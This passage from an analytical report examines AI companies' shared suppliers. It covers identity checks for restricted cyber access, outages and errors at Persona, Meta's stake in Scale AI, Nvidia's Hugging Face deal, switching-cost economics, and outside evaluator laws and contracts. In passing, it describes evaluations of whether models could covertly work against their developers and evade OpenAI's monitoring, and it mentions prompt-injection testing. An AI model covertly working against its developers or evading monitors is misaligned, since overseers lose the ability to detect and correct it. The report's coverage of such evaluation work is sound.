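If 1 per cent of requests are harmful, failing open is better as long as one harmful request does less damage than 99 legitimate ones are worth. A bot that reads a public web page does very little damage, so a broken bot filter should usually let traffic through. But when a model will help write working attacks on other people's computers, a single successful attack could do far more damage than 99 sessions of honest work are worth. If attackers rush in while the control is broken, as Turner expects, the harmful share rises, and at 10 per cent the threshold falls from 99 to 9.

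By this test, both of Cloudflare's proxies handled the fault badly for ordinary websites. The newer one crashed and so failed closed. The older one's effect depended on its default score of zero, which meant "bot". If the default had been a high score, the same fault would have let everyone in, including all the bots.

Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control who can open their internal applications, came closer to what a security team would want. Most new logins failed, and nobody whose login failed reached an application, but people who had already logged in could carry on. This does less harm than shutting everyone out. However, changes to the settings failed or spread very slowly, so a company that needed to remove somebody's access during the outage might not have been able to.

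If its identity check breaks, an AI developer can also fail closed for the restricted features only, and keep serving the ordinary model with ordinary safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both do something similar when people fail the check, letting them keep the access they already had.

### One identity checker for two rivals

Persona runs identity checks for both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds the pictures of applicants' documents and faces, and Anthropic does not keep copies. OpenAI began checking organisations in April 2025 (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025) and added its programme for cybersecurity workers in February 2026. It is less clear which outside firms, if any, check identities for other large AI developers.

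Anthropic's counterpart to that programme also covers customers who get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They apply through Anthropic's own portal, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Buying the model from another cloud company therefore doesn't give an applicant a separate review. The code editor Cursor also relies on Anthropic's decision, and Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* states that it checks every two hours whether an applicant has been approved.

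Persona checks a person's identity, and the AI developer then applies its own rules to decide who gets the restricted features. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher said that he had passed Persona's check but that OpenAI had still refused him, although Anthropic had approved him at once. One user's account is thin evidence, but it suggests that the two companies make these decisions fairly independently even though both use Persona.

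### When the checker is down

Persona's status page entry *Degraded performance* (2026) records a full outage on 4 February 2026. According to Pingoru's copy of the company's notices, *Persona Identities incident* (2026), the outage began at 19:24 UTC and Persona was processing checks again by 20:45. The notices don't name the customers involved. Some people applying to AI companies probably had to wait, but nobody has documented it.

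This kind of outage does much less harm than Cloudflare's. Every request to a website behind Cloudflare passes through it, while an applicant normally goes through Persona only once. People already approved can keep working because the AI developer stores the result. An 81-minute outage therefore delays some new applicants by an hour or two.

Persona also depends on outside suppliers. In June 2026 a fault in Google's cloud storage slowed Persona's document and selfie checks in the United States for 2.6 hours, according to IsDown's *Increased latency for verifications* (2026). IsDown's *Outage in Persona* (2025) reports a 23-minute slowdown in August 2025 caused by a network provider. An AI developer that hired a second identity checker would want to know whether that checker also used Google's cloud storage.

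### When the check is wrong

A wrong result from an identity check can last much longer than an outage. In October 2026, Persona mistakenly flagged some people as risky because of bad risk data about internet addresses, according to Pingoru's *Persona Identities Outage History*. Such an error can affect applicants to several companies at once, but there is no public evidence that anybody lost access to an AI model because of this one.

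Some people did lose access because of a fault at OpenAI. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity workers, now called Daybreak, has a lower tier, Daybreak Blue, that individuals can join. On about 19 August 2026, members began to report on OpenAI's forum that their approval had vanished without warning. In the thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI blamed a "technical issue" affecting a limited number of users and told them to verify again. Several said the new check rejected them, and some said it locked them out after three attempts. One wrote that he had used the tier for more than a month and that support staff could not restore his old verification result or change the new one.

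OpenAI now says on its help pages that it corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologises for the error. It has not published enough for outsiders to tell what went wrong, and it has not publicly blamed Persona. A repair may have cancelled valid approvals. Alternatively, the process may have been failing open, approving people it should have refused, and OpenAI may have fixed this by cancelling the doubtful approvals. In that case, some of the later refusals would have been correct.

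Users can also be locked out when their documents don't match their accounts. In another forum thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer said his Taiwanese identity card was in Chinese while his OpenAI account was in English. The check reported a mismatch and locked. He changed the account to match his passport, but could not try again.

### What leaked from Persona

Persona's most serious known security lapse exposed its code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in February 2026 researchers found readable source files on a version of Persona's service for the US government. The files described 269 checks, including one for suspicious faces, but did not explain what makes a face suspicious. The government version reportedly used the same code as the version for ordinary companies.

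CNews' *ChatGPT и Discord обвинили в сливе данных пользователей американским спецслужбам* (2026), a Russian article that draws on BBC reporting, calls the incident a hack. According to its headline, critics accused ChatGPT and the chat service Discord of leaking users' data to American intelligence agencies. The evidence it describes is weaker. One researcher found references to US and Canadian government agencies in the code and inferred that Persona could send them data, but he published no records of user data going to a government. Persona told the BBC that it does some government work on securing staff accounts, and denied any link with immigration authorities. Discord said its trial of Persona had ended.

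The documented breach exposed code. A theft of applicants' passports and selfies from Persona is only a possibility, but it would be serious because it could affect people who had applied to either AI company. They could not replace their faces the way victims of the LiteLLM attack could replace their stolen keys.

### Another way in

The two companies treat a failed applicant differently. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says staff cannot override a result, and retries or appeals are available only where the process offers them. OpenAI used to be more flexible in at least some cases. An older forum reply, in *Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI, or get registered*, offered a manual review to someone whose successful check had not registered. In the thread about the refused security researcher, OpenAI's support staff said the cyber programme allowed no retries or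 appeals, which is slightly stricter than the current rules.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check fails | Another attempt, if the process offers one | Several attempts, then a help form |
| Company refuses cyber access | Support staff cannot override the decision | New application after seven days |
| Applicant works for an organisation | Separate application by the organisation | Separate application by the organisation |
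| Access in the meantime | Whatever the applicant already had | General models, plus any lower tier granted |

People who believe Anthropic has wrongly banned their account can appeal formally, but for a refused cyber application, Anthropic suggests reapplying with stronger evidence. An organisation may struggle to find out what to strengthen. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists broad grounds for refusal, such as the legal environment an organisation works in and whether it mainly serves military or police customers. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews every applicant in collaboration with the US government.

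Retrying a check helps only with some errors. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest applicants. If the cause is random, such as a blurred photograph, and attempts are independent, only 8 in a million would fail three times in a row. If the cause is a document that the software can't read, all 2 per cent will fail however often they try. Those people need a different kind of check, for the same reason that a company needs a backup with a different supplier.

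But unlike a backup for a website, a second way to prove identity also gives impostors a second chance. If each check independently accepts 1 per cent of impostors, and passing either is enough, nearly 2 per cent will get in. An impostor may also find it easier to persuade a sympathetic support worker than to fool a camera. That is a reasonable argument against letting support staff override results, but a weaker one against a separate appeal team that can see why the check failed and ask for a different document, particularly when the company itself may have made the mistake.

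## When a shared supplier is bought: Scale AI and Hugging Face

Persona checks identities for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither owns it. Scale AI, which supplied training data and evaluations to several competing AI developers, was also independent of its customers until June 2025, when one of them, Meta, bought almost half the company. Reuters soon reported that some other customers were preparing to leave, although Scale was still selling the same services.

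### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI hires people to write, rank and correct answers, which developers use to train language models. It also builds tests, and in February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, chose it as an outside evaluator. Its customers have to reveal a lot. For example, a developer that wants better answers on tax law must explain what a good answer looks like, and may send samples from an unreleased model.

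Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a non-voting stake of 49 per cent in Scale, which valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale said it would remain independent and continue to protect its customers' data.

Non-voting shares limit Meta's formal control of Scale. According to the Reuters report *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, customers feared that Meta could still learn their research priorities and plans. Even if Scale kept Meta out of its files, Wang would know what he had already learned about Meta's competitors.

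| Customer | What the press reported in June 2025 | Did the Meta deal cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to cut ties and met Scale's competitors the same week | Probably, though it had been spreading its work among suppliers for over a year |
| Microsoft | Was pulling back | Probably |
| xAI | Was looking to leave | Probably |
| OpenAI | Was phasing out its work with Scale | Only partly, since it had begun before the deal |

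The Google, Microsoft and xAI reports came from unnamed sources about a day after Meta's investment became official. OpenAI confirmed its own decision to Bloomberg a few days later. Its finance chief had just said publicly that OpenAI would keep Scale as one of many suppliers, so the deal may have sped up a departure that was already under way.

Google was Scale's largest customer. Reuters reported that Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17 per cent of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14 per cent of its staff. Its new chief executive, Jason Droege, said the company had expanded too quickly and also mentioned changes in demand, so the layoffs don't show how much business Scale lost because of the deal.

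Meta didn't rely on Scale alone either. TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* reported in August 2025 that Meta's new AI group was also buying data from two of Scale's competitors, Surge and Mercor. Some of the group's researchers reportedly thought Scale's data was worse, which Meta disputed.

### How switching costs affect prices

The economist Paul Klemperer set out the standard theory of switching costs in his 1987 paper *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*. He distinguishes the cost of making the change, the cost of learning to use a new product, and costs that suppliers create on purpose, such as losing a loyalty discount by leaving.

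Suppose a rival supplier charges 100 a year and moving to it costs 60. A customer that expects to use the service for three years would pay the rival 300 plus the 60, or 360 in total. That is 120 a year, so the present supplier can charge up to 120 before the customer gains by leaving. In general, the highest price is

*r* + *S*/*T*,

where *r* is the rival's yearly price, *S* is the switching cost and *T* is the number of years over which the customer spreads it. A customer that plans only one year ahead would tolerate a price of 160, and one that plans ten years ahead would tolerate 106.

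The extra revenue makes new customers worth competing for. Suppose the service costs 100 a year to provide, and a supplier can charge a new customer 120 in each of the three years after the first. It will earn 60 more than its costs in those years, so it could charge as little as 40 in the first year and still break even. The customer would pay 40 + 360 = 400 over four years, the same as at 100 a year.

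In this example, suppliers compete for new customers by offering discounts as large as the later overcharges, but real customers may do worse. A supplier that has to charge everyone the same price may keep it high to earn more from existing customers rather than cut it to attract new ones. Klemperer's 1995 survey, *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, concluded that switching costs generally raise prices. But Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi simulated markets for orange juice and margarine in a 2009 paper, *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, and found that moderate switching costs could lower prices.

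A cheap first year also carries risks for customers whatever the average price. A contract can fix the price for four years, but it is much harder to fix how carefully the supplier checks its test environments. The supplier can save money by letting quality fall until customers are just short of leaving. It can also be sold, and the new owner may want something other than customers' fees.

The same formula can account for a customer's fear of a new owner. Suppose a developer thinks that staying with a supplier partly owned by a rival would cost it 50 a year in lost secrets. The most it will pay the supplier then falls from 120 to 70. If providing the service costs 100, the supplier can't profitably keep the customer, even though leaving is as expensive as before.

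### Were Scale's customers locked in?

Google's plan to leave is good evidence that it wasn't locked in. Training data is fairly easy to buy elsewhere, because the customer keeps what it has already received and new work comes in separate projects. Reuters' sources said the usual contracts allowed a quick exit. Google also already had other suppliers, so it had done part of the work of switching before Meta invested.

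The departures don't show that switching costs were low, though. In the example above, a customer will leave a supplier that charges the same as its rivals if it would pay more than 20 a year to be rid of its fear. A developer that believes a competitor might see its plans could accept a very large switching cost. Customers leaving over a small price rise would be stronger evidence that switching costs were low. It would also help to know how much work Google, Microsoft and xAI moved, but none of them has published this.

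These were also some of the richest companies in the industry. A smaller customer with only one supplier and no staff to rewrite its labelling instructions might have stayed, and the press would probably not have reported it.

OpenAI trusted Scale's evaluations for longer than it trusted Scale's training data. In February 2026, eight months after saying it was phasing out its work with Scale, OpenAI recommended Scale's SWE-bench Pro to the whole industry. Using the public part of a benchmark requires much less trust than a private evaluation by Scale's staff would have, because a developer can run it on its own computers without telling Scale anything about its models, and can check the problems for mistakes. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July because many of the problems were broken.

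A developer that left Scale for Mercor, which competed for this work, avoided a conflict of interest but still depended on a supplier it shared with its rivals. Mercor later suffered the breach that may have exposed several developers' training methods.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, serves a much larger and more varied group than Scale. OpenAI's models broke into it in July 2026, and on 3 September Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, which holds over 3 million models, half a million datasets and a million applications.

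The site also performs some functions of an evaluation and access-control service. It distributes the problems in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and it lets a model's publisher require people to apply for permission before downloading the model.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), which also quotes him calling concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". A year later Delangue approached Nvidia himself. He said Hugging Face needed more resources and scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*.

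*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Nvidia would take a very long time to recover the price from Hugging Face's current income, so it presumably expects to benefit in other ways, such as through demand for its chips.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole industry. He said developers would not need Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy models through it. The site would accept open models from every developer and continue to support different clouds and chips from different makers.

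These promises rule out the crudest kinds of favouritism, but Huang's post gives no end date and no way to enforce them. It also doesn't cover how the site ranks models in search results, or who at Nvidia may see what companies do there. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), social media users pointed out that Nvidia could arrange for models to run fastest on its own chips. That would not break any of Huang's promises.

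Nvidia's rival chipmakers have the most obvious reason to worry. They use Hugging Face to test and optimise their hardware, and The Indian Express suggests they may become less willing to rely on it. An engineer who uses it to prepare popular models for an unreleased chip could reveal something about the chip to Nvidia, much as Scale's customers could reveal their training plans to Meta.

A supplier can also drop a customer because the customer has a new owner. After SpaceX bought the parent company of the code editor Cursor for $60 billion, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November 2026. OpenAI said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract.

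### What users could take elsewhere

Much of what Hugging Face hosts could move to another site. DW notes that people can download and modify the open models. Many licences also allow people to republish copies, and the Chinese company Alibaba already runs a similar site, ModelScope. Hugging Face's main library, Transformers, is open source, so others could maintain a version that fetches models from a different site.

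Other things are harder to copy:

- The accounts and permissions that decide who may download restricted models.
- The discussions and download counts that help people choose among 3 million models.
- The references to Hugging Face in other people's software, which somebody would have to find and change.

Hugging Face's audience is probably the hardest part to move. Developers publish where users already look for models, which gives users a reason to keep looking there. The same network effect keeps laboratories reporting a common benchmark. A chipmaker could copy every popular model today and still depend on Hugging Face for models released next month.

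Hugging Face's users may be less locked in than Scale's customers because anyone can download the files without asking. But they may also be more locked in, because thousands of organisations would have to move together to recreate the site, whereas Google could leave Scale without waiting for Microsoft.

### Where the deal stands

The sale still needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, how Nvidia could use the site to harm rivals, and who Hugging Face's competitors are. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, dates the Reuters report to 28 October.

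Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* says that the department has opened an investigation into the deal. Reuters more cautiously described questions asked about the deal during the department's ongoing, years-long investigation of Nvidia's conduct, and noted that this investigation may lead to no action.

Huang resigned on 12 November, after Nvidia's board cited personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the board does not intend to bring him back. The finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company for now. Delangue said Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, but the company gave Mint no further details about the sale or any talks with Kress.

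There is no public sign that Nvidia has withdrawn the promises. But the person who made them left ten weeks later, before Nvidia owned the site. Regulators could make some of the promises binding conditions for approving the deal, which would protect users better than relying on the next chief executive to share Huang's views.

How Nvidia treats SchedMD may be better evidence of what it will do. Nvidia bought SchedMD and its open-source software, which helps run supercomputers, in December 2025 and promised continued access and support. The purchase worried some AI specialists, and NDTV says the Justice Department has also examined it. If Nvidia supports competitors' chips in that software as well as its own, Hugging Face's users will have more reason to believe the promises.

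### When openness pays

Katz and Shapiro's 1985 paper on network effects also explains who wants interoperability. Suppose two services let companies exchange evaluation results. One has 80 customers and the other has 20, and each customer values a service at $1 for every company the service lets it reach.

| | Larger service's value to a customer | Smaller service's value to a customer | Extra price the larger can charge |
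|---|---|---|---|
| Separate services | $80 | $20 | $60 |
| Interoperable services | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Every customer gets more value when the services connect, but the larger supplier loses its advantage, so it will tend to resist while the smaller one will want to connect. The larger supplier may still gain if a connected market attracts many more customers, or if it makes its money from something else.

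Nvidia makes its money from chips. Suppose 100 developers build with open models, and 75 of them choose Nvidia's chips while Hugging Face treats all chips equally. If Nvidia made the site favour its own hardware, its share might rise to 90 per cent, but some developers might give up on open models and stop buying its chips. Nvidia would end up with fewer customers if more than about 17 of the 100 gave up, since 90 per cent of the remaining 83 is about 75.

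If rival chips improve and only 50 of the 100 would choose Nvidia freely, about 44 would have to leave before the tilt hurt Nvidia. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Nvidia has most reason to keep Hugging Face neutral while its chips are well ahead, and less reason as competitors catch up. Giving Nvidia chips a slight advantage in speed or search results is also more likely than banning other chips, because few developers would leave over a slight advantage.

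OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March 2026, raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Promptfoo's software tests AI applications built on many developers' models for weaknesses such as prompt injection. OpenAI said it would build the technology into its own platform for business agents. A company could end up using a tool owned by OpenAI to decide whether an application built on Claude is safe. Developers also have influence when they pay for evaluations of their own models, but in this case one developer would own a tool used to test its competitors' products.

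OpenAI said it would continue the open-source version of Promptfoo. The licence lets others copy and develop the code even if OpenAI changes its mind, and customers can keep their test definitions as text files. But a tool that simulates attacks needs regular updates, and Promptfoo has run part of its attack generation on its own servers, which a copy of the code would not include. If OpenAI stopped updating the open-source version, users could keep their existing tests fairly easily but would need someone else to write new ones.

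### Making it cheaper to leave

Common formats and legal rights can each reduce part of a switching cost. Suppose the 60 in the earlier example is made up of 15 for recovering old records, 20 for changing the software that produces new ones, and 25 for retraining staff and repeating tests. If the supplier exports the records for free, the highest price it can charge falls from 120 to 115. If both suppliers also accept the same format, that price falls to about 108, and the 25 for retraining and repeating tests remains.

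| Measure | Cost it reduces | Cost it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Exportable logs | Losing past records | Making sense of them in another system |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Rewriting the software that produces logs | Rebuilding alerts, reports and missing details |
| Inspect | Rewriting tests for another model or evaluator | Finding experts, secret tasks and secure computers |
| EU Data Act | Exit fees and long notice periods | Technical work, retraining and comparability |

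An exported log is only useful if the new system can interpret it correctly. One supplier might record a blocked request as an error, while another might record it as a successful safety check. A company that combined the two suppliers' logs would see its error rate change on the day it switched, even if nothing else did.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, addresses part of this by standardizing the names for the data programs record. Its conventions for generative AI include names for the model requested and the number of input and output tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). A company that follows these conventions can send its records to a different monitoring service without rewriting each application.

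The conventions have changed over time. In 2025, for example, the project renamed the field that identifies a model's provider, so a search for the old name would miss newer records. The conventions also advise against recording the text of prompts and answers by default, because it may be sensitive. That is sensible for privacy, but a company investigating an incident may then find that its portable records show when a model answered but don't include the text of the answer.

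Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation framework, makes tests more portable. An evaluation in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring method. The same evaluation can run on models from many providers. Inspect also saves a detailed log of each run, which another evaluator can read and often score with a different method without paying to run the model again.

If Irregular's clients had all their tests in Inspect, they could move them to another evaluator more easily. They would still need people who understand hacking and a secure place to run the tests, and an evaluator may refuse to hand over secret tasks that it wrote. Widespread use of Inspect also increases the risk that a single flaw will affect many evaluations at once. But because Inspect's code is public, no buyer could take the existing version away.

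Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of cloud and other online data-processing services a right to switch. A supplier can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days after that. If it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible, it has up to seven months. Customers then have at least another 30 days to retrieve their data. Suppliers may charge no more than the move costs them until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date.

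These rules would probably cover a hosted gateway or logging service with customers in the EU. The Act would help a customer export its records, but it doesn't require anyone to rewrite the customer's applications, and the customer may still owe a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. The supplier can also withhold data that would reveal its trade secrets, which might include how it calculates a risk score.

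The Act is much less likely to cover a team that tests a model by hand or hires experts to write training data, because this work is not mainly a computing service. It would therefore have done little for Scale's customers. Even where the Act applies, it requires a supplier to erase a customer's stored records after the customer leaves, but Google was partly concerned about what Wang already knew.

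## Outside evaluators in law and in company pledges

The Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave a supplier, but several laws and pledges from 2026 push AI developers to use suppliers by requiring or encouraging them to hire outside evaluators. The Irregular incidents and similar failures had already increased demand for such checks. These measures could bring more evaluators into the field or send more work to the few that developers already trust.

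### What is binding, and when

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside evaluation. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The duty covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit the Act's most significant departure from the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

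The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on its safety framework, a published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The auditor does not have to test a model, and could do much of the job by reading documents and interviewing staff.

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework his law creates as voluntary. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed a planned state commission and state safety standards from the bill.

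From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit in California to register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an ordinary test of a model's hacking ability probably isn't one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to working "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess its controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls the commitment voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing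 method.

| Rule | Who is evaluated | Who may evaluate | Binding? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A competent third party with experience of frontier safety experts and no financial ties to the developer | Yes | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Any AI company that chooses to be | Organisations that the state designates | No duty to hire one | In force 1 January 2027, criteria due a year later |
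| California AB 1405 | Companies that have a covered audit | Registered auditors | Yes, for auditors | 1 January 2029 |
| White House Accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | An independent auditor or evaluator | No | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Both states try to avoid duplicate work. SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar requirements. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own rule if the federal one requires equivalent audits. This saves money, but one mistaken audit could then count as proof of safety under several sets of rules.

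### Who would qualify

Under AB 1405, licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting the independence and reporting standards if they follow their own profession's. Large accounting firms already audit internal controls, so they could take on covered audits fairly quickly, and they could probably do the Illinois audits too if they hired some specialists. That would increase the supply of compliance auditors, though a few large accounting firms might then do most of the work. It would do little to increase the number of people who can judge a model's answers about pathogens.

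Other provisions shrink the pool of eligible auditors. A registered auditor may not assess its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the company. It also may not assign anyone who has worked for the company on the audit's subject in the past 12 months. These rules are sensible, but they can exclude the specialists who know a developer's systems best, because those specialists have often helped to build them. Suppose six firms are competent to audit a developer. If two have designed its safety controls and a third has a financial tie to it, only three can take the job.

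State designation under SB 813 might help newcomers by giving them a credential to show developers in place of a history of testing unreleased models. How much it helps depends on what the agency accepts as "demonstrated expertise". If the agency accepts only past work at frontier laboratories, newcomers will need that experience to be designated, just as they already need it to get such work.

### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

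On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work with some of a company's internal systems and staff. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table below also draws on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

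| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and whether its monitoring recognises such behaviour | Still to be agreed in part, with the scope of the monitoring study under discussion in November |
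| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and, in 2027, how their results affect release decisions | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI chooses which employees the six may speak to, and can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. As the blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may describe how a redaction affects its conclusions.

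Information from employees is harder to publish. Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it or independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers should at least learn that something is missing.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also publish findings. OpenAI has said more generally that reports from this first phase will follow.

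These terms compare well with those of an earlier pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and gave the company a 61-page report. They could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

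The agreements compare less well with the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with the same level of access as employees. Thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says the terms do not meet that pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has a say over who is on some of the teams and gives each evaluator different terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

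METR also works for Anthropic, under the agreement to investigate that company's hacking incidents. Those terms seem more generous in one respect, because Anthropic's staff can share confidential information with METR, whereas Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects. But METR is investigating past incidents and Apollo is assessing a model in training, so the comparison doesn't show which company is more open overall.

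METR's work for both OpenAI and Anthropic matters more for concentration. In the second half of 2026, METR took part in the monitoring pilot and the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI. It also investigated Anthropic's incidents, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, and studied how AI speeds up the company's research. It has agreed to two more assessments at OpenAI. Transluce and Goodfire add some capacity, but OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on METR for much of their most sensitive outside scrutiny.

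### A shortage is different from market power

Having few evaluators can cause a shortage, in which there is more work than evaluators can do. It can also give an evaluator market power, meaning that it can demand a high price or dictate terms because its customers have no good alternative. The two problems have different remedies.

Suppose six developers each need one audit, which costs $500,000 to carry out, and each would pay up to $2 million. If five competing evaluators have room for one audit each, one developer goes without, and the developers bid the price up towards $2 million even though no evaluator has more than a fifth of the market. If enough people are then trained to carry out two more audits, the evaluators have to compete for work, and the price falls back towards $500,000.

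Now suppose a single evaluator can do ten audits. Every developer can get one, but the evaluator can still charge nearly $2 million because the developers can't go elsewhere. Adding a second evaluator would lower the price, but training more people for the existing one would not.

The evidence from 2026 fits a shortage better than market power, and the shortage is partly of time and access as well as people. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, two of its staff and one outside researcher initially had two days on site at OpenAI and six in the end, or at most 18 person-days in total. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Irregular also works to deadlines of only a few days. A new evaluator would face the same deadlines and access limits, because the developers largely set both.

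Apollo's embedded evaluation project will take six people four months, or 24 person-months. Repeating it once a year at all six companies that signed the Accord would take 144 person-months, or 12 people working full time. It would take 36 people if all six companies wanted it during the same four months, which could happen if release dates or legal deadlines coincide. Even 36 people is a small number for an industry of this size, but they would have to understand frontier models and be acceptable to companies that fear leaks to their rivals.

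For now, developers have most of the power over evaluators, because they can refuse an evaluation altogether. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Evaluators with market power would presumably not let a developer choose whom they interview.

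From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have a signed audit report, so they will no longer be able to pressure an auditor by threatening to skip the audit. They can still threaten to hire another auditor, but the strength of that threat depends on how many other qualified auditors are available.

### How an approved list can end in one supplier

Suppose a state approves five evaluators, A to E, and six developers must each choose one. All five do equally good work, worth 10 to a developer, and charge 8. But A is the best known to customers and journalists, which is worth an extra 1 to a developer. Every developer gains 3 by hiring A and 2 by hiring anyone else, so all six hire A.

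Each developer has the same small reason to prefer A, even though A is no better at the job and nobody has tried to create a monopoly. SB 813 may supply one such reason. When somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit performed to one of the bill's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that expects to defend itself before a jury would probably prefer an auditor the jury finds impressive.

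By the next year A's lead has grown, because it has done six audits of frontier developers and the others have done none. Any rule that rewards experience now favours A. B to E may stay on the approved list long after their specialists have taken other jobs.

An official who checks the six contracts separately will find nothing wrong. In each, A has the right expertise, no financial stake in the developer and a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Even thorough separate checks will miss the concentration, because it comes from A holding all six contracts.

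Separate checks can favour concentration in one respect. An auditor that gets all its income from one client has good reason to please that client, so a careful official will prefer an auditor with many clients. The table below assumes that every audit costs the same, that A has no other income, and that each developer not using A uses a different evaluator.

| Developers using A | Share of A's income from each client | HHI, by number of audits | Developers who lose their evaluator if A stops |
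|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2,222 | 2 |
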